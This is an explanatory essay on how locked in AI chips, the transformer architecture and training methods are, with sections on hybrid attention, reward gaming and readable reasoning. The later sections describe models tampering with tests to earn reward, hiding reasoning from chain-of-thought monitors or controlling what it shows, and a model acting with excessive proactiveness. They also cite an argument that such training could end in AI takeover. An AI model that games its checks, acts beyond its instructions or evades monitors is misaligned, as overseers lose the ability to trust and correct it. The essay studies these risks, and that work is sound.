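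Researchers can also train models of several sizes with each method and compare how quickly the results improve as size increases. A method that starts behind but improves faster is worth a larger trial, although the reactor industry's experience shows the risk of relying too much on small tests. Success on different brands of AI chip is weak evidence for a method, because nearly all of these chips are designed for matrix multiplication.

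On present evidence, deep learning beat symbolic AI on merit, and hardware mainly determined when. There is no similar evidence about methods that today's chips run badly. "Merit" in Sutton's sense means performance on the task, not how easily people can predict or check a system's behaviour. Klinger and colleagues list deep learning's unreliability in unfamiliar situations among the reasons to keep pursuing other approaches. If deep learning won on performance while other people bear some of that risk, the problem is harm that prices don't reflect.

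### How firm the commitment is in 2026

Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Part of the company's market position comes from CUDA, the software platform it released in 2007 for general-purpose programming on its GPUs. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips. Most people who train a standard network never use CUDA directly, because libraries such as PyTorch handle it for them. Someone who invents an unusual operation may have to write it in CUDA by hand, so the people with the most unconventional ideas are among the most dependent on it.

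CUDA has not stopped large companies from using other chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds around 25% of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in TPUs. Two generations of TPU account for about 23% of Stanford HAI's count of notable models by training chip. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists models trained on chips from more than one company, such as Amazon's Nova Pro, which used both Amazon and Nvidia chips. The capacity figures are approximate because Epoch AI converts chips to a common unit by their top arithmetic speed, and real performance also depends on the task.

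AI coding tools should make it easier to move between chips. They are well suited to rewriting a function for another chip, because a program can automatically check that the new version gives the same answers and measure how fast it runs. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important matrix operation in the training of its Gemini models by 23%. That speedup was on chips Google already used, and Nvidia's customers can use similar tools to tune their code for Nvidia. Even so, these tools should help newcomers more than Nvidia, because they would help most where the existing software is poor.

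Chips built for a single architecture would be a much firmer commitment. In 2024, the start-up Etched announced a chip called Sohu that runs only transformers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for transformers could hold back text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage and then refine it repeatedly. These models usually contain a transformer themselves, however, so the concern is better founded for architectures that replace the transformer's central operation.

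How much of the money already spent would be wasted depends on what came next. Roughly, the main assets compare as follows.

| Asset | Use for a new network based on matrix multiplication | Use for a method based on other operations |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | Full | Mostly full |
| GPUs | Full, after some software work | Possible, but often slow |
| TPUs and similar AI chips | Usually good | Poor for many operations |
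| Transformer-only chips | None, or very little | None |
| CUDA and machine-learning libraries | Mostly reusable | Main operations need new code |

The industry is therefore much more firmly committed to matrix multiplication than to the transformer. Even that commitment is less fixed than it looks, because most of the equipment is new. Stanford HAI estimates total computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, and about 60% of that was less than a year old at the end of 2025. Capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continued, each year's new chips would have more than twice the capacity of all the older ones combined. Unlike railways, AI companies choose most of their equipment again every year. They stay with the same kind of chip mainly because of their software and staff, and because they expect the next model to resemble the last.

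The companies that design the leading models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud providers. These two companies would lose less than the chips' owners if a new method made today's chips obsolete. But if the method needed a very different chip, they would have to persuade a cloud provider to buy it or raise the money themselves.

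## The transformer and its challengers

Engineers can build many kinds of neural network out of matrix multiplications, so the industry's choice of chips doesn't by itself explain why almost every large language model is a transformer. Google researchers designed the transformer for translation in 2017, and others soon applied it to images, speech and protein structures. Since 2025, several large developers have replaced much of its central operation, attention, in models they offer to customers. Their experience is the best available evidence of how hard it is to move away from the transformer.

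### Attention and its cost

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives a score for each. It raises the number e to the power of each score and rescales the results into shares that add up to 1. The token's new content is the average of those tokens' values, weighted by their shares.

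If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the tokens' weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If the first token's score were 5, its weight would be about 98%. The exponential lets the layer put almost all the weight on one token, even in a long text.

Recurrent networks, which dominated language processing before 2017, read one token at a time and keep a running summary. Each summary depends on the one before, so a passage of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 successive steps, however many arithmetic units the chip has. During training, a transformer receives the whole passage at once. Within a layer, its comparisons between tokens don't depend on one another, so a GPU can make them all in parallel. This made transformers much faster to train, although they still generate text one token at a time.

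The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A passage of 1,000 tokens needs about a million comparisons in each layer, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about ten billion, or half as many if each token is compared only with earlier ones. The model also has to store every token's key and value. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 attention layers. According to SGLang, which makes software for running large models, a request of a million tokens would take up about 105 gigabytes on a GPU, more than an Nvidia H100 can hold, if all 93 layers stored keys and values for every token, even in compressed form.

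### What a fixed-size summary loses

Linear attention avoids the growing record by changing the order of the arithmetic. In ordinary attention, the exponential applies to each query and key jointly, so the layer has to keep all the keys until the query arrives. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) explains that linear attention replaces the exponential with a product of two separate terms, one from the query and one from the key. The layer can then multiply each key by its value before the query arrives, add the result to a running total and discard both. When a query arrives, the layer multiplies it by this total, which stays the same size however long the text is. State-space models, such as Mamba, also keep a fixed-size summary.

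Such a model is recurrent, like the networks that transformers replaced. But its updates are simple enough that a chip can process a long stretch of text in chunks, so training can still run in parallel.

The summary becomes less exact as it fills up. For example, a summary with room for two numbers can store the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 9 under the key (0, 1), giving a total of (5, 9). Looking up (1, 0) then returns 5. But a third key has to overlap with the first two. Storing 2 under (0.6, 0.8) changes the total to (6.2, 10.6), so looking up (1, 0) now returns 6.2. Real summaries hold far more numbers, but they can also run out of room. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that this weakness has limited the use of linear attention for tasks such as completing code, where a model has to find one exact name. Newer versions recover some of the precision by adding gates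 that control what the summary keeps.

Most developers therefore use hybrids, which keep full attention in some layers and use a method that needs less memory in the rest. K3 has 69 linear layers, whose summaries take up about 54 megabytes per request, and 24 full-attention layers, which keep the full record. At a million tokens, those 24 layers need about 27 gigabytes, compared with about 105 if all 93 layers kept the full record.

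### Matched comparisons

Claims to have improved on the transformer have a poor record. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published modifications in the same codebase and found that most made no meaningful difference. Claims that the transformer outperforms other architectures also need checking. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that convolutional networks, the older architecture for images, became competitive with transformers on large image datasets once they had the same engineering improvements.

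In 2024, for a fair comparison, researchers at Nvidia trained a transformer, pure state-space models and a hybrid on the same data, each with 8 billion parameters. The pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but fell behind when they had to copy from the prompt or learn from examples in it. The hybrid, which had a few attention layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

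*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) tested models with 3 to 24 linear layers per full-attention layer, along with a pure linear model and a standard transformer, at 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. General language ability hardly depended on the ratio, but recall improved as the share of full attention rose. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical result for tasks in which each step needs the answer to the previous one, such as finding the employer of a person's mother's doctor. On these tasks, adding linear layers to a model with a few full-attention layers barely helps, even when the number of linear layers grows exponentially.

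In *Kimi Linear* (2025), Moonshot AI reported the most favourable result for hybrids. It trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid did better on every task the company tested, scoring 51.0 against 47.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less memory for its record of the text, as expected when three in four layers no longer keep one. Moonshot AI was testing its own invention, but it published the trained models for others to check.

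Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, came to the opposite conclusion at about the same time. Its earlier models were hybrids, but it returned to full attention for MiniMax-M2 in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led the model's pretraining, explained in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the earlier hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. MiniMax then tried a different hybrid for M2, in which some layers use a sliding window to attend only to the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the results, both from pretraining and after further training.

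| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating with the help of reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
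| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid did about as well as full attention on short tasks but mostly did worse on long ones. However, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) finds that a sliding-window hybrid can match or beat full attention if the model can learn to give every token little or no weight when nothing in the text is relevant. Sun denies that the lack of this ability was MiniMax's problem. Timing is a more likely explanation, because MiniMax introduced the windows partway through pretraining. Sun says that the parts of a network that search the whole text form early and that later training can hardly change them. This is path dependence within a single model, so a late conversion is a poor test of what a hybrid could do if it were trained as one from the start.

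Standard benchmarks can miss large losses in a model's abilities. Jolicoeur-Martineau and Cameron's team took existing transformers and, without retraining them, restricted each layer's attention to the first 4 tokens and the latest 60. On average, the models kept 99.0% of their original score across six common benchmarks. But on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems that a model has to work through in writing, one model's score fell from 75.6% to zero. With a 512-token window, it scored 41.7%, higher than the two linear-attention conversions of the same model, which scored 2.8% and 29.6%.

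Better tests are expensive. MiniMax trained its variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, and each trillion is about 3% of what M2 needed. Few universities or start-ups could afford that, so the companies with the largest investment in the transformer are best placed to find out whether something else works better.

### Hybrids at full scale

MiniMax dropped full attention again in its next model, M3, which uses sparse attention and so compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. MiniMax says that M3 needs a twentieth of M2's computation per token on a text of a million tokens. Sun had expected the change because most of the obstacles were immature software and weak tests, and "all of these seem solvable". The blogger tscholak, whose team builds hybrids, had argued when MiniMax returned to full attention that its reasons strengthened the case for hybrids.

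Other released hybrids include Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and, at a much larger scale, Moonshot AI's K3. *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the previous model, K2, but that figure also includes the effects of better data and other design changes. K3 still trailed the best proprietary models when it came out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the architecture of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those are hybrids too.

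One obstacle that Sun listed was prefix caching, which saves money by reusing work when many requests begin with the same text. Existing software did this for full attention but not for K3's linear layers. Moonshot AI wrote the missing code and contributed it to vLLM, a free program that many companies use to run models. Increasing returns have thus begun to help a challenger, because the next company to adopt this kind of attention won't have to write that code. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists a competitor's model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as already using the same linear layers.

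Switching may also become easier for developers who already have a good transformer, because they can convert it into a hybrid model. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this conversion as a choice of which layers should keep full attention. There are about 10.5 million ways to choose 8 layers out of 32, so developers need an efficient way to search them. Conversion preserves most of what the original model learned, including any unsafe behaviour.

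### Diffusion, world models and their backers

Text diffusion changes how a model generates text more than it changes the model's architecture. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters released in early 2025, is itself a transformer. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size, though the two were trained on different data, so this wasn't a matched comparison.

World models learn, often from video, to predict how a scene will change, so that a system can plan by simulating the results of its actions. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in unfamiliar laboratories. V-JEPA 2 is itself built from transformers. Nobody has compared a world model with a language model on the same tasks and budget, and it isn't obvious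 which tasks would make the comparison fair.

Investors have put substantial sums into these approaches. Liquid AI, which grew out of MIT research on alternatives to the transformer, raised $250 million in December 2024 in a round led by the chip maker AMD. Inception, founded by the Stanford researcher Stefano Ermon and colleagues, raised $50 million in November 2025 for text diffusion. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta to start AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. These sums are enough for serious trials but small compared with what the leading developers spend on computation. They also fund less architectural variety than they might appear to, because diffusion and world models can both use transformers.

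### The case against a monoculture

Fishman and Hancox-Li describe two waves of unification. Deep learning sidelined other methods around 2015, and transformers then replaced the separate kinds of network used for language and images. One benefit is that a language researcher can now borrow techniques from a vision paper. But they argue that switching to anything else is extremely hard, because the software, skills and published results all favour neural networks. Someone who develops a rival image classifier from Bayesian statistics, for example, starts with none of these advantages.

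Fishman and Hancox-Li's epistemic objection is that scientists trust a result more when different methods lead to it, and a field with only one method loses that check. Their main ethical objection concerns repeated errors. If five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time, the chance that all five reject the same person is about 1 in 3,000 when their errors are independent, but 1 in 5 when they all use the same model. They add that whoever controls a general-purpose model gains power over many areas of life at once.

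However, the employers' problem comes from using the same trained model, not the same architecture. Two transformers trained on different data could produce different results for the applicant, while a transformer and a state-space model trained on the same biased hiring records might both reject the applicant.

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, want teams of varied AI agents to do research and check each other's work. A model that reviews its own answer will probably miss the same things twice, but models with different architectures, they argue, are far less likely to make the same errors. They give the example of stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on the idea almost stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing it, and it turned out to be right.

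The ulcer case supports keeping several lines of research open, but it provides little evidence about whether a transformer and a state-space model have different blind spots, which Singer and Garzino Demo don't measure. Researchers could test this by training different architectures on the same data, and the same architecture on different data, then comparing how many mistakes each pair shares. Variety also has limits. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite work by Grim and colleagues showing that real experts can do substantially better than a diverse group of non-experts.

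Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, makes the most sweeping version of the complaint. The brain uses differently structured regions for vision, movement and memory, whereas AI developers cut an image into patches and feed them to the same architecture they use for words. Seol blames this "structural monoculture" on the hardware lottery. But the brain's solution need not be the best one for a computer, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Seol would also need to explain why transformers overtook convolutional networks on images, even though convolutional networks were inspired by the visual cortex and ran well on the same GPUs.

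### Three depths of entrenchment

The pace of recent changes is evidence against an extremely high switching cost. Moonshot AI released K3's weights on 27 July 2026 and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. In those 100 days, it replaced full attention in all 24 layers that still used it. Raschka explains that each of these layers now selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for a token to draw on. Fishman and Hancox-Li were writing about neural networks as a whole, though, and their argument is stronger at that level.

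| What would change | Record so far | Main cost of switching |
|---|---|---|
| A component, such as the type of attention in some layers | Developers replace components within months | Engineering time and new software for running the model |
| The architecture, for example by removing attention altogether | Hybrids are common, but no leading developer is known to have gone further | A large training run to find out whether the new design works |
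| Learning by large-scale training | No rival method has comparable general ability | Most of the field's chips, software and expertise |

Components are not locked in, since Moonshot AI gained by changing them without waiting for its competitors. The architecture is a borderline case, because a hybrid is still a stack of layers, some of which compare tokens directly. Developers may keep those layers because exact recall is useful, not because they are locked in. Large-scale training is the most entrenched of the three. Hybrids, diffusion models and world models all depend on it, so their success would not reduce its dominance.

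Many researchers used to doubt that large-scale training could go much further. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that about two thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. The accompanying report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and causal reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

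The survey's respondents were judging much weaker systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) cited the survey and found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. A year later, an early version of K3 was doing most of its developers' work on speeding up GPU code. In an astrophysics project, K3 finished in about two hours what Moonshot AI estimates would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. By December 2026, unreleased models had helped find the cryptographic weaknesses that hastened the post-quantum migration. Methods have changed since the survey, so this progress doesn't prove the 76% wrong, but it weakens the argument that developers will soon have to abandon large-scale training because it has stopped working.

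### Whether a new architecture would be safer

A different architecture would not necessarily be easier to understand. Full attention keeps a separate record of every token, so researchers can see which earlier words a layer drew on, although this only partly explains a model's answer. Linear attention adds all the tokens' contributions into one total, which makes them harder to separate. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes patterns peculiar to hybrids, with spikes of unusually large internal values just before the full-attention layers and plateaus between the spikes. Researchers have spent years studying the insides of transformers, and they would have to redo some of that work for a new architecture.

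Seol proposes building AI from separate modules for vision, memory and decisions, with standard connections between them, so that people could inspect each part knowing what it was for. But one of Seol's own examples shows why this may be difficult. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers with about 3,510 transistors. The methods failed to identify the distinct functional blocks that engineers had designed into the chip, even though Jonas and Kording had its complete wiring diagram. Modules help people who already know what each one does, but if training determines what happens inside a module, knowing its label may not be enough to understand it.

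Control seems to depend even more on training. Moonshot AI warns that K3 is prone to "excessive proactiveness" and may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. The company attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks, and does not mention the attention layers. A full-attention model with the same training would probably have the same fault. Architecture could still matter for safety if it let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, which would make the model harder to monitor.

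## Training methods and readable reasoning

Developers can keep the transformer and still change how they train it. Over the past decade, the leading training method has changed three times, and each change took one to five years to go from a first convincing result to a widely used product. Training methods therefore look less entrenched than chips. But today's methods also lead models to work through hard problems in ordinary language, a side effect that helps people oversee AI and that newer methods may remove.

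### From game scores to checkable answers

In the mid-2010s, the most impressive AI systems played games. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that turns an agent's behaviour into a score, and games come with one. In 2013, DeepMind's agents learned to play Atari games using the game score as the reward. Its Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training partly on games against itself, with a reward based only on who won.

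Most tasks have no built-in score, so researchers wrote reward functions by hand, often with odd results. In one simulation, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The agent flipped the block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the block.

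Some safety researchers feared that the field would get stuck with hand-written rewards. In one early forecast, researchers grew comfortable with improvised rewards for many separate tasks, until somebody combined the results into a general and possibly dangerous system. Software libraries and textbooks would favour hand-written rewards and make the alternatives harder to try. The forecaster thought two alternatives were probably safer: imitation, in which a system copies what people do, and learned rewards, in which it infers what people want from their judgements. But the forecaster expected only weak lock-in, because researchers would flock to learned rewards once somebody clearly showed that they worked better.

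Imitation was the first training method to become dominant. In pretraining, models learn to imitate human writing on a huge scale, without a reward function. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and by 2020 GPT-3 could perform many tasks given only a few examples in the prompt.

Learned rewards took longer to reach language models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two short clips looked better. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, and then trained the robot to score well with it. OpenAI used the same method to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, published the result as InstructGPT in early 2022, and used the method again for ChatGPT that November. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original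 GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used in pretraining.

Most recently, developers adopted large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model tries a maths problem or a programming task many times, a program checks the answer or runs the code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the first results that gave the company confidence in this method came in mid-2023. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that models learned to form their own chains of thought. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method four months later.

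| Change | First convincing result | Widely used product | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| From games to pretraining | 2018 | 2020 | Neural networks, GPUs and training software, but not the reward functions |
| Adding human feedback | 2017, on simulated robots | 2022 | The pretrained model, and learning algorithms first tested on games and simulated robots |
| Adding checkable tasks | 2023 | 2024 | The pretrained model, human feedback and much of the reinforcement learning software |

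The changes were quick because each developer could adopt a new method alone and benefit immediately. Developers also added the last two to the existing recipe instead of replacing it. Pretraining has stayed in place throughout, so it is the most entrenched part.

The early forecast was right that hand-written rewards were only weakly locked in. Both of the alternatives it favoured became standard within a few years. But developers then went back to using hand-written rewards alongside them, which include tests that check a program's output. They did so because these rewards made their models better at hard problems, and old libraries and textbooks had little to do with it.

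### Learning to game the score

A model can often earn its reward in ways the developer didn't intend, and training strengthens those too. Suppose a model has to fix software bugs and earns a reward when the tests pass. In 99% of attempts it tries to fix the bug, which works 30% of the time. In the other 1% it tampers with the tests, which always works. If each round of training scales each approach's share in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of tampering to honest attempts grows by a factor of 3.3 per round. Tampering rises from 1% of attempts to 3%, 10%, 27% and then 55% after four rounds.

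If honest attempts succeeded 90% of the time, tampering would take 44 rounds to make up half of all attempts. Gaming therefore spreads fastest on tasks that the model finds hard, which are also the tasks developers most want to train on. Real training is more complicated because the model also gets better at honest work and developers close the loopholes they find, but any loopholes they miss continue to earn rewards.

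Learned rewards don't remove the problem, because a model can also learn to write answers that look right to the people who rate them. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* describes training one powerful network on a wide variety of tasks with human feedback, a recipe close to today's, as the most straightforward path to transformative AI. In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra expects an AI takeover eventually if developers keep training more powerful agents with human feedback and automated rewards, even if they test for unintended behaviour and change the training to eliminate it. One reason to take this seriously is that when people punish the gaming they notice, the training also favours gaming that escapes their notice.

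The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning. He accepts the good behaviour of models such as Claude as some evidence about current systems, but thinks many of the reasons for comfort have applied less over time. If so, the balance between the two stages matters more than their order. A model that gets a little reinforcement learning after a lot of pretraining may stay close to the human behaviour it learned to imitate, and more reinforcement learning could pull it further away.

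Even a small amount of extra training may not be safe. Jeremy Gillen, another safety researcher, once taught that models trained by imitation are only simulators and would stay safe after a little extra training. Gillen now calls this wrong in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* and attributes the mistake partly to trying too hard to learn from "the current top-performing technology".

Reward gaming is closer to an externality than to accidental lock-in, since developers would probably choose reinforcement learning again if history were rerun. Buyers do bear some of the harm, however. A customer who pays for working software gets no use from code that only passes the tests, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the gaming that customers notice. They have less reason to look for gaming that customers don't notice and that could later harm other people.

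### Written and internal reasoning

Some models reason in words partly because the transformer architecture limits how many successive steps they can compute before writing a token. Information in a transformer passes from the first layer to the last. A later token can draw on what the network computed for earlier ones, but information from the last layer can return to the first only through the token the model writes. If a model has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, a task with 200 successive steps takes at least four passes. The model has to write down interim results to carry them from one pass to the next.

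Pretraining on human text gives models a strong habit of using words roughly as people do, though the written tokens could in principle be a private code. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, add that models may also write out their reasoning when they don't need to. This habit is less dependable, because a model could drop it without losing the ability to do the task.

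Written reasoning is useful for oversight because developers usually reward only the final answer. A model trained to give harmless-looking answers may still write "Let's hack" in its reasoning, because training did not penalise writing that. A second model can read the reasoning and flag such passages before the first model acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* finds that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and answers alone.

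Alternatively, the model can reason in internal numbers. In 2024, Hao and colleagues fed a model's last internal state back in as its next input, in place of a word. A looped model instead runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Four loops through 60 layers would provide 240 steps, enough for the task above without written notes. People can access these numbers, but they can't read them as they would a sentence.

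The main efficiency argument for internal reasoning is that words carry much less information than a model's internal state can. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. The internal state behind that choice might consist of 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits. Much of this capacity is probably redundant, but even a small part of it could hold several possible solutions at once, while a written sentence tends to commit to one.

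Models can learn written reasoning from the many worked solutions on the internet, but no comparable collection of useful internal states exists. Training a model to pass internal states from one token to the next must also proceed step by step, which loses some of the parallel computation that let transformers overtake recurrent networks. Looped models avoid most of this loss because they repeat their layers within each token and can still process a whole passage at once. This makes them look like the more serious challenger to written reasoning.

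A looped transformer may already be in wide use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*), but OpenAI has not published enough about its design for outsiders to check. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

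The length of a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to how much of its thinking people can see. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two looped models from the Ouro family at four and eight loops on eight kinds of task. On most tasks, the models wrote about the same amount at both settings. Changes in the length of the text did not correlate significantly with changes in how well a monitor could judge the models' behaviour.

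### Keeping reasoning readable

In July 2025, 41 researchers, many of them from competing AI companies, signed the position paper by Korbak and Balesni's team. They called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity and listed ways to lose it. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers depends less on text that people wrote or judged, so it could make the reasoning drift away from plain English. Developers could also reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, which would teach models to make their reasoning look good. New architectures could remove the need for models to write out their reasoning.

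Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If readability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. The recommendations are not absolute, and a developer might reasonably accept slightly less readable reasoning for much better behaviour. Some dangerous actions may also need too little reasoning for anyone to catch them by reading it.

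Developers can lose readable reasoning without adopting a new architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied how well models reason without writing anything down. This ability improves as pretraining lowers a model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token. This is likely because writers often leave out the steps between a question and a conclusion, so a model has to work out those steps internally to predict the conclusion well.

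Almost every developer tries to lower perplexity, because that is the goal of pretraining. The transformer still limits how many steps a model can do without writing them down, but better pretraining lets it do more within that limit. Readable reasoning could therefore fade as pretraining improves, even if no developer decides to give it up.

The OpenAI team also measured whether models can control what their written reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI had reported the encouraging result that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more training after pretraining. By November, Wang and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make them better at it. The ability to reason silently and the ability to control written reasoning are both imperfect measures of what a monitor would miss, but the March result no longer looks safe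 to rely on for reassurance. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), however, finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely than smaller ones, whatever training they receive after pretraining. The two findings are compatible, since a model may follow its written steps when it produces them and still be able to do more and more tasks without them.

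Developers may also be able to train for readability directly. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. If a reader thinks answers A and B are equally likely, reasoning that makes it certain the model will choose A provides one bit of information, while reasoning that leaves the odds even provides none. The method improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing through earlier training, and it also helped with models that didn't have this problem.

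*Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether such gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. The method is also in tension with the common precaution of not training directly on a model's reasoning, in case the model learns to write reasoning that no longer reflects how it reaches its answers. OpenAI has committed to this precaution for its leading models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Bakker and Anwar reduce the risk by leaving the monitor out of training, so the model never gets a reward for fooling it.

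The precaution of not grading a model's reasoning is itself hard to keep. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, though its investigation found that this was unlikely to have substantially harmed monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the investigation's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

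Readable reasoning was one of the more promising candidates for lock-in that helps safety, but little stops developers from abandoning it. A developer can move to internal reasoning without waiting for others, and it benefits immediately if the resulting model is faster or more capable. It would lose a good way to find faults in its own models, but other people would bear part of the risk from weaker oversight. Pachocki, who signed the 2025 paper, has warned against a race that would make models impossible to monitor. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. However, a developer that kept reasoning readable while its competitors did not could lose customers to them.

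Customers can't easily insist on readable reasoning because they often can't see it. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives them summaries instead of the full reasoning, and that several Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend full publication because fear of embarrassment could push developers to train the reasoning to look safe. A regulator could ask for test results without creating that pressure, and the EU's code of practice already provides for developers to report on monitorability to the European Commission's AI Office.

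### Safety research and language models

Safety researchers also have a stake in the current kind of AI. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that for its approach to work, advanced systems "have to keep looking like LLMs" with readable reasoning. Otherwise, developers would need a second model to translate the systems' internal reasoning into text. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call chain-of-thought monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and they have released tests and code for others to use. This creates increasing returns in research, because each shared test makes the next study of language models easier but does little for research on other kinds of AI.

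Safety research has followed fashion before. Much early work concerned idealised agents that maximise a numerical goal, and it might have started with a different subject if the field had had different founders. *Demanding and Designing* (2021) describes how fashions in machine learning influence technical and policy debates, and argues against treating useful intelligence as reward maximisation alone. Researchers moved on to language models within a few years, so they can adapt, but they did so only after the technology had changed. A similar delay could be dangerous if the next change is sudden.

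In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a learning system closer to the human brain will. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance assume that language models will develop smoothly into superintelligence. Many of them agree, when asked, that a different kind of system might become superintelligent first, but they answer every other question as if it won't.

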